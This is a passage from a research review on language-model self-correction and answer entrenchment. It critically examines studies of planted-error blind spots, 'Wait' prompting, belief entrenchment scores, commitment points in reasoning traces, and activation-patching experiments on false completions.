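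The benchmark also can't measure the corruption rate, because every planted answer is wrong and changing it can't lower accuracy. This matters because "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by making models change right answers too. Adding "Wait" after right answers would show whether the word makes a model check its work or just switch answers.

### A habit missing from the training data

Tsui's explanation is that ordinary models are trained on few examples of self-correction mid-answer. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in datasets used to teach models to follow instructions. In the five ordinary datasets, the median example contained none. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

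To test this, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning datasets, which cut its blind spot by 76%. The blind spot shrank even on maths problems, although more than 98% of the examples did not involve maths. This suggests the model probably learned to recheck its work in general rather than to do better arithmetic.

Reasoning models, which recheck without being told, had a small or even negative blind spot. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B averaged 12% accuracy on errors in its own reply. Adding "Wait" raised this to 87%, slightly above the 84% it reached with reasoning on.

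In two small models, Tsui found a direction in the internal activations that separates errors in the user's message from errors in the model's reply. Shifting the activations towards the user's side increased correction. The word "Wait" also increased correction but barely moved the activations along this direction. It therefore doesn't seem to work by making the model treat its own text as someone else's, and there seem to be at least two ways to trigger correction.

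### What newer comparisons add

The blind spot also appeared in two commercial models, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, ran a more controlled comparison on nine models. They planted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and let it continue for two turns. For each combination of model and task, they kept 30 problems on which the model had not objected, then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In some versions, they first repeated the false step as a message from the user, as the output of a tool or as an entry in the system's memory.

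The model had to respond to the same request every time, so it couldn't stop. Llama-3.3-70B never named and rejected the false step in maths problems when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning. When the step also appeared as a memory entry, the model did so 87% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 53% to 93%. At least one outside label produced a statistically significant rise in 10 of the 12 combinations. In a control on Qwen2.5-72B, repeating the step inside the model's own reasoning added only 7 points, so the label mattered much more than the repetition. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, caught the error every time under every label.

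But these figures measure whether a model explicitly rejects a false step. Models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false step, so failing to reject it doesn't mean the model was trapped by it. Relabelling made no significant difference to final answers in these runs.

One of Chen and colleagues' results on final answers fits the attractor account well. On maths problems that Qwen2.5-72B had already solved, they planted a false value and checked whether it became the final answer. It did about 83% of the time when the value was in the model's own reasoning, and at most 3.3% of the time when it came from outside. The answer depended strongly on the starting point, though the test covered one model and about 30 problems. Resistance to outside errors is also fragile. When the false value was in a memory entry, one instruction to treat the entry as true raised the rate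 from 3.3% to 70%. In Reitich's experiment, Llama gave up many right answers after seeing a weaker model's solution.

Chen and colleagues found no benefit from putting "Wait" at the start of a user's message. Tsui put it in the model's own reply, where it forces the model to continue, so the two results don't contradict each other.

The ordinary models in these comparisons all date from 2025 or earlier, and today's leading models are reasoning models. The blind spot may already be mostly gone in those models, at least for errors as simple as these.

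### A shallow basin or a check that never starts

"Wait" doesn't tell a model what is wrong. If it leads the model to correct an error, the wrong state may have been shallow enough that a small push was sufficient. Alternatively, the model may have been able to correct the error all along, but nothing prompted it to try. In that case there may have been no basin, because the model had never tested its answer.

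The second reading fits the evidence better. If the basin were merely shallow, many kinds of small push should work, but in Chen and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-72B the effect depended heavily on the kind of push. A warning that previous thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate of explicit correction from 17% to 3%. Plain brackets around a repeated copy of the false step raised it to 33%, and a memory label raised it to 70%. Tsui's training result also supports this reading, since a few thousand examples of self-correction on other subjects were enough to change the behaviour.

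Both readings make a deep basin around these planted errors unlikely. But both experiments end after a single attempt at correction, so they can't show whether the errors would come back under further review.

### Planted errors and a model's own

Planted errors seem to behave differently from natural ones, which would make these results matter less. Tsui also collected maths and factual errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, then presented them to the models as the user's errors. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. By comparison, when the hardest set of planted errors appeared in the user's message, 11 of the 14 models reached the right answer more than half the time.

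Part of the reason is that a model's own errors come from harder questions, which is also what makes them different from planted errors. A planted error often replaces a correct answer that the model would normally give, but the model's own error may be the answer it would normally give, and changing the label does not affect that. The trivia errors that Tran collected, which persisted even in a fresh chat, fit this pattern.

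Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the errors that models had the information to catch. Some of those catches might be lucky second attempts, which a resampling baseline would reveal. Tsui also points out that the 64.5% doesn't estimate how often models fail to correct their own mistakes in ordinary use. For natural errors, the label on the text seems to be a fairly small part of the problem.

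*Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having a model review its work in a new session, so that the work no longer appears as its own output. The paper doesn't measure the blind spot directly, and the results on natural errors suggest that relabelling alone would help only modestly.

### A spectral theory of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation. They track the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it carries from one token to the next. For each step t, a matrix Jₜ describes how a tiny change in the state before the step alters the state after it. Multiplying these matrices over a whole text of T tokens gives the error-propagation operator,

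F = J₁J₂…J_T.

Such a multiplication stretches or shrinks some directions in the state space without otherwise changing them. The spectral radius, ρ, is the largest of these stretching factors, ignoring sign. An error in the corresponding direction grows by 30% if ρ is 1.3 and shrinks by 20% if ρ is 0.8. Petrova and Vejsiu's main theorem is that a model has the blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1.

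Even if the theorem were right, it wouldn't show that wrong answers are attractors. Small displacements shrink near an attractor, but a radius above 1 would mean that an error grows and carries the model away from the path it would otherwise have followed. We still wouldn't know whether the model stays where it ends up.

The proof also has serious gaps. It assumes that a radius below 1 makes every error shrink over the text, but that is true only after enough repeated applications of F, and F covers the whole text in a single application. The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has a radius of 0.5, yet it turns (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), which is about ten times as long. A more basic problem is that the proof doesn't justify the difference between the user's errors and the model's, which the theory was meant to explain. It assumes without justification that a user's error enters as a fixed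 token and escapes the growth, but a transformer converts every token in its window into hidden states by the same procedure, whoever wrote it.

A second theorem concerns "Wait". It gives each such word a sensitivity, κ, which measures how strongly the word disturbs the hidden state, and states that correction starts when

κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

The proof derives the opposite inequality, with κ below the threshold, and then reverses it in words. Petrova and Vejsiu's first theorem allows a blind spot only when ρ is 1 or more, where the threshold is zero or negative and they call it "vacuous". To account for "Wait", they set ρ to 0.95, which gives a threshold of 0.026, and report a sensitivity of 0.243. But by their first theorem, a model with a ρ of 0.95 has no blind spot for "Wait" to remove. The formula also couldn't produce a figure like 89.3%, since a word either clears the threshold or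 doesn't.

Petrova and Vejsiu's results table lists a blind spot of 64.5% without help and 6.9% with "Wait". These figures match Tsui's averages over 14 models, where "Wait" reduced a 64.5% blind spot by 89.3%. Petrova and Vejsiu present them as results for four models, but another of their tables gives blind spots of 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4% for text models of those kinds, which average 36%. The "Wait" figures therefore appear to come from Tsui, and they don't test the theory.

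The remaining evidence is the measured radius, which was 1.31 and 1.22 for two ordinary models with large blind spots, and 0.81 and 0.74 for two reasoning models with small ones. This agrees with the first theorem, but it would also agree with a theory based on almost any other difference between ordinary and reasoning models. A better test would change the radius within one model and check whether the size of the blind spot changes with it.

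### Beliefs that predict their own change

Planting errors requires a known right answer. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that works without one. The test uses a rule of rational belief. If you can already predict that more thought will make you more confident, you should be more confident now. A rational reasoner's belief may rise or fall with further thought, but the average change should be zero whatever the starting belief.

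The test has a few steps. A model reasons about a question such as whether some event will happen. A second model, GPT-4o, reads the reasoning and rates the expressed belief at each stage from 0 to 1. He and colleagues subtract each earlier belief from the later one, then fit a straight line across many questions:

change in belief = β₀ + M × prior belief.

The slope M is the Martingale Score. For a rational reasoner it should be zero. If the slope is 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.8 rises by 0.05 more, on average, than one that starts at 0.3 (or falls by 0.05 less). A positive slope means that initial differences in belief widen, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. In the two-state theory of revision, these differences shrink each round, giving a slope of −(c + γ).

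He and colleagues tested six models on forecasting questions, on contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and on decisions about whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper. They ran the models with no system prompt, with one that encouraged critical thinking, and with one that told the model to stick to its prior belief. With chain-of-thought reasoning, 51 of the 54 slopes were positive. The slopes averaged 0.037 per reasoning step for forecasting, 0.103 for contested opinions and 0.086 for paper decisions. At 0.07 per step, a gap between two starting beliefs would nearly double in ten steps if nothing else affected it.

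The pattern did not hold when two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions: 12 of the 18 slopes were negative and none was statistically significant. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had slopes on contested opinions about half those of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same developer, though He and colleagues did not study reasoning models systematically. The effect of the prompts is a bigger problem for the measure. The average slope was 0.082 when the prompt told models to stick to their prior and 0.072 when it encouraged critical thinking, a difference well within the margin of error. The only three negative chain-of-thought slopes also came from the prompt that told models to stick to their prior.

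Using a second model to judge beliefs is a weakness. Random errors by the judge would push the slope down, because rating a starting belief too high makes the later change look too small. The larger risk is that models open cautiously and end firmly. Suppose a model has already made up its mind on two questions, and the judge reads its opening as 0.6 on one and 0.4 on the other, and its conclusion as 0.8 and 0.2. The slope is 2, although the model never changed its mind. Other judges agreed fairly well with GPT-4o, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.78 for three models and 0.88 and 0.72 for two people. But they all read the same cautious openings, so their agreement doesn't rule out this error.

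A positive slope can be harmless, because if a model's first beliefs are underconfident, moving further in the same direction makes them more accurate. He and colleagues measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and what happened. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. For chain-of-thought forecasting, setups with a slope near zero scored slightly better than 0.25 and those with a slope around 0.04 scored worse, which suggests that the growing confidence was mostly unjustified there. However, this is a correlation between setups, and He and colleagues did not find it for paper decisions. Across all setups, they also used the absolute value of the slope, so a model that moved predictably away from its first belief counted as badly as one that moved further toward it.

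The regression also compares different questions rather than the same question with different starting beliefs, so it can't show that changing the model's starting belief would have changed its conclusion.

### Evidence against an answer already given

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested how models respond when new facts overturn a conclusion. For example, a model might learn that birds normally fly and that Kit is a bird, conclude that Kit flies, and then learn that Kit is an exception. The actual test used invented words so that models couldn't rely on memory, and the researchers computed the right answer after every new fact. The models received outside evidence rather than reflecting on their own answers, but the test directly measures whether an earlier answer makes it harder for a model to reach the right one.

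They measured confirmation bias on turns where the model had just answered "yes", as the gap between its accuracy when the next fact supported that answer and its accuracy when the next fact defeated it. The table gives this gap in percentage points for two kinds of problem. Default rules have exceptions, as in the example, while in inheritance problems, categories inherit properties from the broader categories they belong to.

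| Model | Default rules | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini (reasoning) | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended thinking | 1 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 | 48 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9 | 25 |

On default rules, when a fact defeated GPT-5.1's "yes", the model answered correctly only 3.5% of the time. Across all the models, 17 of 19 combinations of model and problem type showed a statistically significant bias, but its size varied. In one of the 17, Qwen3-32B with extended thinking on default rules, the gap was under one point.

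Extended thinking nearly removed the bias in Qwen3-32B, and this is a good comparison because the model is otherwise the same. But the result doesn't show that reasoning always helps, since GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering and had a 67-point gap on default rules.

GPT-5-mini's failures seem to come more from not correcting its answer than from not noticing the evidence. When asked what effect a defeating fact had, it correctly said 95% of the time that the fact weakened the conclusion, but it gave the right updated answer only 20% of the time. However, the results depend on the order of the questions. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect first, Gemma-4-31B's success at recognising a weakening fact fell from 97% to 26%, and Qwen3-32B's bias without extended thinking rose from 67 to 82 points.

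A model that copied its last answer would score 100% on supporting facts and 0% on defeating ones, as would one that always answered "yes". The gap is therefore at most evidence that the model persists in its answers. One could test whether the earlier answer is responsible by giving the model the same facts in a new conversation without its previous replies. If it still answered "yes", the earlier answer would not be the cause.

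Sadhu and colleagues also counted how often a model kept its initial answer when the right answer changed during the conversation. On default rules, Qwen3-32B did so 48% of the time without extended thinking, and GPT-5.1 43% of the time. GPT-5-mini did so only 2% of the time, even though it failed on most individual facts that counted against its answer. A model can therefore show a large bias on single turns and still rarely keep its initial answer when the right answer changes.

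## Studies of reasoning traces: when the answer settles and whether later checks change it

The experiments described so far tested answers that a model had already given. A reasoning model does much of its checking earlier, inside the trace, where there is no obvious "before" and "after". To study this, researchers define the model's state at a given point in the trace as the answer it would give if stopped there. They estimate that answer in three ways.

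In candidate-answer extraction, a second language model reads the finished trace and marks every line that states an answer to the question. It would mark "so the answer is 5?" but not "let's try to solve this". The method needs only the text, but it misses any answer the first model reached without writing it down.

In forced answering, the researcher cuts the trace at some point, adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and records what the model writes next and the probability it assigned to that text. This produces an answer wherever the trace is cut, even where the model wouldn't have offered one. For example, a model halfway through a sum may repeat the latest number.

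A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations, which it does without interrupting the model. But it shows only that the activations contain information about the answer, and the model could still change that answer.

### Most rechecks end with the same answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, extracted candidate answers from 3,427 traces by each of eight reasoning models, on five sets of maths problems. They treated the text between one candidate and the next as a reflection, and sorted reflections by whether the answer was right before and after. More than 90% of reflections kept the same answer, whether right or wrong. Those that corrected a wrong answer usually made up less than 2%.

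This is weaker evidence of entrenchment than it sounds, because most of the answers under review were already right. DeepSeek-R1's first candidate was correct 89% of the time, and a perfect checker would have confirmed all of those answers. Repetition also inflates the share of confirmatory reflections. A trace that fixes an error once and then restates the right answer four times adds one corrective reflection and four confirmatory ones. The extractor was instructed to record every restatement, so some of these "reflections" may involve no checking.

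A better measure is the share of wrong first answers that ended up right. Kang and colleagues don't report it, but their accuracy figures give an estimate. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy rose from 81.2% at the first candidate to 84.7% at the end, a net correction of 19% of its wrong first answers (3.5 of 18.8 percentage points). Across the eight models, this net rate runs from 7% to 19%. The true correction rates are at least as high, because the net rate subtracts answers that went from right to wrong.

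The averages hide large differences between problem sets:

| Problem set | Qwen3-8B, first to final accuracy | Wrong answers recovered (net) | DeepSeek-R1, first to final accuracy | Wrong answers recovered (net) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% to 82.1% | 2% | 89.6% to 90.0% | 4% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% to 70.8% | 9% | 85.8% to 86.2% | 3% |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% to 80.3% | 28% | 78.4% to 82.6% | 19% |
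| AMC | 91.6% to 92.8% | 14% | 96.4% to 95.8% | None (small loss) |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% to 97.4% | 67% | 95.2% to 98.4% | 67% |

Both models corrected two thirds of their wrong first answers on MATH-500, the easiest set, but almost none on the two AIME sets, which come from a difficult American school competition. They also rechecked least on the sets where they made the most errors. Qwen3-8B, for example, stated an average of 6.9 candidate answers per trace on MATH-500 and 3.7 on AIME 2025.

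The MATH-500 figures may be too high. Human readers judged about 6% of the extracted candidate answers to be extraction errors, and DeepSeek-R1's first candidate on MATH-500 was wrong only 4.8% of the time. Some apparent corrections could therefore be cases where the extractor mistook an intermediate number for an answer.

Stopping the model early is a more direct test. Kang and colleagues trained a small detector to end Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first candidate answer. This reduced token use by 30% and average accuracy by 3.8 points. On MATH-500, the error rate rose from 2.6% to 5.6%, so the reasoning that normally followed the first answer removed about half the errors. This is an upper estimate of the benefit of later checks, because accuracy would also fall if the detector stopped the model before it reached a first answer.

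### Training on rechecks mostly improves the first answer

Kang and colleagues also asked whether training on traces full of rechecks teaches models to correct errors. They took traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B that reached the right answer and stated it more than six times. They made six versions of each trace, ending after the first through the sixth candidate answer, and trained two ordinary models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on equal amounts of text from each version.

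With Qwen3-8B's traces, the six-candidate version produced accuracy 4.05 points higher than the one-candidate version. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for only 0.3. With DeepSeek-R1's traces, the gain was 3.8 points, and later corrections accounted for 1.15 of those, or nearly a third.

These traces offered little correction to learn from, since they mostly rechecked answers that were already right. Another experiment addressed this by varying the share of corrective traces in the training data from none to all. For each of about 6,000 problems, Kang and colleagues had one trace that corrected a wrong answer and one that only confirmed a right answer. After training, they measured how often a wrong candidate led directly to a right one. For Llama, this happened 5.0% of the time after training on only confirmatory traces and 5.3% after training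 on only corrective ones. For Qwen, the rate fell from 4.1% to 3.6%.

So training on examples of correction improved correction no more than training on examples of confirmation did. In Tsui's experiment, by contrast, training on a few thousand reasoning traces removed most of a model's blind spot for planted errors. Both results make sense if a model easily learns to recheck its work, but correcting a natural error also requires finding a solution it missed the first time.

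Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, had a similar effect. In two pairs of models compared before and after this training, first answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of later reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points.

### Final checks that changed only the formatting

After reaching an answer, reasoning models often go over the solution again. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, examined these final checks in an earlier version of DeepSeek-R1 and in QwQ, another open reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1's checks fixed five wrong answers, all by changing the formatting. QwQ's checks fixed none and made three right answers wrong. Most of the checks repeated earlier reasoning and added very little. Some of the corrections in Kang and colleagues' data may also be formatting changes.

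Chen and colleagues also sorted 277,534 steps of reasoning into 17 types. When the models reflected, they mostly looked back for mistakes, and much less often worked out why an attempt had failed or changed their strategy as a result. To test whether fuller reflection would help, Chen and colleagues took 62 cases in which one of the two models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each trace after the first wrong answer and added instructions and examples showing how to find the cause of an error, consider alternatives and adjust the strategy. The models then got 43 of the 62 right (69%).

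This is fairly good evidence that most of these errors were not in deep basins, since a prompt that did not contain the answer dislodged them. It is weaker evidence that the prompt would help in practice, because only wrong answers went through review, as in the protected runs of Huang and colleagues, and an instruction to find the cause of an error implies that there is one. The study also had no resampling baseline. DeepSeek-R1 solved 87% of the AIME problems in the main dataset, so it might have solved some of the 62 by starting again.

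The pattern may be changing. In MiniMax-M2, a newer model, right answers came with a larger share of self-checking steps than wrong answers did, which was not true of the earlier models.

### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut reasoning traces after every sentence and made the model answer at each cut. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on MATH-500, AIME 2025, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA.

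Confidence in the final answer usually rose in a single jump. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise between consecutive sentences was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence where this jump occurs the commitment boundary. Gemma often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, depending on the task, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. After the boundary, confidence never fell below the midpoint between its level without reasoning and its level with the full trace. Scalena and colleagues describe the remaining text as "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without influencing it.

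This result may not hold for the kinds of traces the study excluded. It excluded traces in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and those in which the reasoning raised confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. It also excluded traces in which a different answer began with the same token as the final one, because the confidence measure used only the first token. This last rule removed about 9% of traces overall, but 57% of Gemma's on AIME 2025.

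The rule about the correct answer matters most here, because a model will usually give the correct answer if reasoning has greatly raised its confidence in it. Traces that settled on an error should therefore be mostly missing. The commitment boundary is mainly a finding about how models reach and keep right answers, so it is not evidence that they become entrenched in wrong ones.

To check that the later text really had no influence, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME 2025 traces by up to 5 in either direction and forced a new answer:

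| Share of numbers altered | Answer survived, numbers altered before the boundary | Answer survived, numbers altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The two conditions kept different amounts of text. When Scalena and colleagues altered the earlier numbers, they deleted everything after the boundary, so the model had only the damaged derivation. When they altered the later numbers, they kept the whole trace, including an undamaged derivation that was enough to produce the answer. A fairer test would damage the early part and leave the later part in place. If the answer then survived more often than it did with the later part deleted, the later text would be contributing to the answer.

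The model still uses what it writes after the boundary. Deleting all of that text never changed the answer, but altering half the numbers in it changed the answer in 28% of runs. Contradictory text can therefore change the answer, and ordinary rechecks probably don't because they seldom contradict it.

### Confident guesses that the model later abandons

The answers in these same traces often changed before the boundary. Scalena and colleagues counted a forced answer as a confident guess if its probability was above the midpoint described earlier. They found that 41% of gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500 and 65% on GPQA-Diamond contained at least one confident guess that differed from the final answer. On MATH-500, these guesses had an average probability of 0.69, and traces that contained one were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer.

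A model stuck on its first plausible answer wouldn't behave like this. Most of the retained traces should end in the right answer, so most of the abandoned guesses must have been wrong. The model therefore corrected, by reasoning alone, errors it had held with some confidence.

The guesses were also not random. When gpt-oss-20b solved the same MATH-500 problem twice, typically 71% of the distinct guesses across the two traces appeared in both. We would expect this overlap if each problem had a few weak attractors that the model entered, stayed in for a while and left.

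This is less impressive than it sounds, partly because some of the guesses are probably products of the method. Gemma sometimes gave 21 as its answer partway through working out 21 + 56 − 7 = 70, and moving on from 21 was just finishing the sum. Also, because the selection removed most traces that ended in an error, it removed the cases where a model kept a confident wrong guess. The data therefore show that models can abandon such guesses, but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

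### Easy questions settle early

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared forced answers and probes with a monitor, a second language model that read the trace so far and named the answer the trace indicated, if any. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recalling facts, and GPQA-Diamond, which requires several steps of reasoning.

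On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start of the trace, long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the probe's and the monitor's accuracy changed over the trace, where zero means they rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The gap between the two benchmarks was smaller for gpt-oss-120b, at 0.435 and 0.227.

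Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps writing as if undecided after its answer has become predictable. On recall questions, this is wasteful but isn't the kind of entrenchment at issue here, because a model that can recall a country's capital has no need to explore. Answers also became predictable earlier in the largest model than in smaller ones trained on its output, presumably because the same questions were easier for it.

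Scalena and colleagues concluded that the model family mattered more than question difficulty for when the answer settled. But they had removed the questions that a model could answer without reasoning, on which Boppana and colleagues found the earliest settling. This difference makes the two results easier to reconcile.

Models also seem able to settle very early on whether to call an external tool, such as a search function. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict this decision in two small reasoning models. Given one case that would end in a tool call and one that would not, the probes ranked the first higher more than 90% of the time, before the models had written any reasoning. The early prediction matched the decision at the end of the reasoning in over 80% of cases. Reasoning could still have changed some decisions, and choosing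 whether to use a tool is quite different from solving a problem.

### What expressions of doubt indicate

Boppana and colleagues examined whether a model's answer is changing when it writes something like "wait, that can't be right". They had the monitor label each step in which the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. Their abstract states that these steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief, meaning the probability the probe assigns to each answer.

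Their figures support the weaker claim that turns are more common in traces where the answer is less settled, though many also occur in traces where it never changed. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces by DeepSeek-R1, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. Turns made up 2.0% of the steps in those traces and 4.5% in the others. Backtracking alone made up 0.1% and 0.3%.

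Turns were an even worse guide to when the answer changed. Boppana and colleagues looked for shifts of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's leading answer and checked whether a turn occurred within ten steps. With DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as elsewhere on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA-Diamond. With gpt-oss-120b, turns tended to come before the shifts. The results also depended heavily on the size of the window. Scalena and colleagues similarly found that words such as "wait" and "but" were about equally common before and after the commitment boundary. Even if a model's own "wait" is a poor sign of whether its answer is changing, inserting "Wait" can still make a model correct a planted error, as in Tsui's tests.

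Some turns do mark real corrections, and these can come after the probe has become confident in another answer. One MMLU-Redux question asked for the output of a print statement in Python 3. DeepSeek-R1 first applied the rules of Python 2, and the probe's confidence in the resulting answer reached 90%. At step 38, the model corrected the version to Python 3, and both its text and the probe's prediction switched to a different answer.

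### Does late reflection only ratify?

These results suggest that models try different answers early in a trace and later confirm the one they have settled on. Some of this pattern is inevitable, because everything after the last change of answer in a trace will look like confirmation.

Suppose a model rechecks its answer ten times, with a 10% chance of changing it each time. This is about the highest rate consistent with the finding that over 90% of rechecks confirmed the existing answer. On average, the last 5.9 rechecks would leave the answer unchanged. In hindsight, the model would appear to have settled about 40% of the way through, even though every recheck was equally likely to change the answer.

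The commitment boundary is better evidence than this, because a model that changed its answer at random would sometimes reach its final answer with confidence, leave it and return. Scalena and colleagues saw no such dips in confidence after the boundary. The final answer seems to become stable once the model reaches it, at least in a set of traces where most final answers are correct.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, provide more evidence that some late text has no effect. Across nine models and seven sets of problems, they converted internal activations into probabilities for the correct answer and compared these with the point at which that answer appeared in the text. The two disagreed on 38% of steps. Of the mismatches they classified, 58% were steps in which the model kept writing while the probability hardly moved. They report that the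 answer never changed during these steps, but they had selected the steps for that kind of stability. More convincingly, replacing the text of such steps left final accuracy essentially unchanged, while replacing neighbouring or randomly chosen steps lowered it more.

### Do wrong answers settle earlier?

If entrenchment causes errors, wrong answers should come from traces that settled too soon. None of these studies tests this directly. Kang and colleagues don't compare the timing of first candidates in right and wrong traces, and Scalena and colleagues excluded most of the traces needed for the test. Li and colleagues' measure tracks only the correct answer. If a model settles on an error at once and never considers the correct answer, the correct answer's internal probability stays low and it never appears in the text, so the measure records perfect agreement between the two.

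The indirect evidence points the other way. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, looked for moments when a model's next-token probabilities became unstable. For each token t, they calculated

Iₜ = Dₜ + Hₜ,

where D measures how much the probabilities have changed since the previous token, and H, the entropy, measures how evenly they are spread over the options. They then noted where in each response this value peaked. In 100 responses by Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, to GSM8K problems, accuracy fell as the peak came later:

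| Position of the peak | Share of responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 57% | 46% |
| Second quarter | 29% | 35% |
| Second half | 14% | 14% |

The study calls instability "corrective" if the response then stabilises and ends right, and "destructive" if it stays unstable and ends wrong. These labels depend on the outcome, and the study did not record whether the model held a wrong answer before a "corrective" episode, so an early peak followed by a right answer may just mean that the model faced a hard choice and chose well. The numbers are also small, with the bottom row amounting to two right answers out of 14. D alone predicted errors barely better than chance, so the signal seems to reflect uncertainty more than switches between lines of reasoning.

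Chen, Wu and colleagues found a similar difference in timing in DeepSeek-R1's traces. New hypotheses came, on average, 35% of the way through traces that ended in a right answer and 47% of the way through traces that ended in a wrong one. On programming problems, the figures were 24% and 35%. MiniMax-M2 showed no such difference. Where the timing differed, models were still searching late when they got the answer wrong, which is nearly the opposite of settling too soon.

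Question difficulty could also explain this, since models search for longer on hard questions and get more of them wrong. A better test would sample many traces of the same question, force the model to answer at points throughout each trace, and measure how often it later abandons a confident answer. Measuring this separately for right and wrong answers, and for early and late points, would show whether wrong answers are harder to leave than right ones and whether they become harder to leave as the trace goes on. Scalena and colleagues sampled 16 traces per question from gpt-oss-20b, so much of this test would require only a different selection of traces.

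## Interventions on hidden activations: whether wrong answers are harder to leave

Researchers can also change a model's internal state partway through an answer and check which answer comes out. Because they choose the change, the result can show cause and effect, which the timing of answers in a trace can't. So far they have mostly done this with small models writing short factual completions without reflection.

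### Layers, the residual stream and activation patching

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, keeps a list of numbers for each token of text. Each layer of the network adds an update to that list, based partly on the lists for earlier tokens. The list is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the newest token's list into probabilities for the next token. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, has 28 layers and uses 1,536 numbers per token.

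Activation patching copies some of a model's hidden activations from one run into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of running a model on "The Louvre is in", saving its activations, and then running it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting some activations with the saved ones. If the model now leans towards "Paris" instead of "Rome", the copied activations carried information about the landmark.

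### True and false completions of the same prompt

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) used patching on Qwen2.5-1.5B to argue that false answers sit in deep basins and true ones don't. Akarlar wrote 61 prompts, sampled 20 completions of each, and labelled each completion true, false or neither by searching for set phrases. For "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", 3 completions were true (Naypyidaw) and 17 were false (such as Yangon). Of the 61 prompts, 27 produced at least two true and two false completions.

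Few of the 27 prompts were simple tests of knowledge. Twelve contained a false premise, such as the Amazon flowing through Europe, and a completion that accepted the premise counted as false. Eight were about invented things, such as a "Krasnov Effect", so the model had no fact to recall.

For eight of the 27 prompts, Akarlar then took a true run and a false run and, just after the first generated token, copied the newest token's state at a single layer from one run to the other. The model finished the completion from there. With three trials per prompt, each layer had 24 trials in each direction. Copying a state from a false run into a true run made the true run end false in 68.5% of trials on average, and in 87.5% at the most effective layer. Copying a state from a true run into a false run made the false run end true in 16.0% of trials on average, and in 33.3% at the most effective layer.

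Akarlar concludes that a false answer is easy to enter and hard to leave. Patching several steps in a row seemed to support this. At layer 20, the share of false runs that ended true rose from 12.5% with one patched step to 33.3% with four, as if patching one step were often too weak to correct the answer.

### What a patch with no effect would look like

The comparison doesn't account for how often the model answers falsely without a patch. When Akarlar sampled new completions without one, only 10.4% were true. That is a suitable baseline for correction, but corruption should be compared with the unpatched rate of false answers, which the paper doesn't report for these eight prompts. Instead, it notes that even the least effective layer corrupted 54.2% of true runs, five times the baseline rate of true answers.

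The sampling phase gives a rough idea of the missing number. Across the 27 prompts, 297 of 540 completions were false (55%), 175 were true (32%) and 68 were neither (13%). So few of the new completions for the eight patched prompts were true that those prompts must have been harder than average, or the scoring stricter. If 13% of the new completions were also neither true nor false, about 77% were false.

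Now suppose that a patch did nothing except make the model start again:

| | Average over layers | Best layer | Patch that only restarts the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True runs that ended false | 68.5% | 87.5% | About 77% |
| False runs that ended true | 16.0% | 33.3% | 10.4% |

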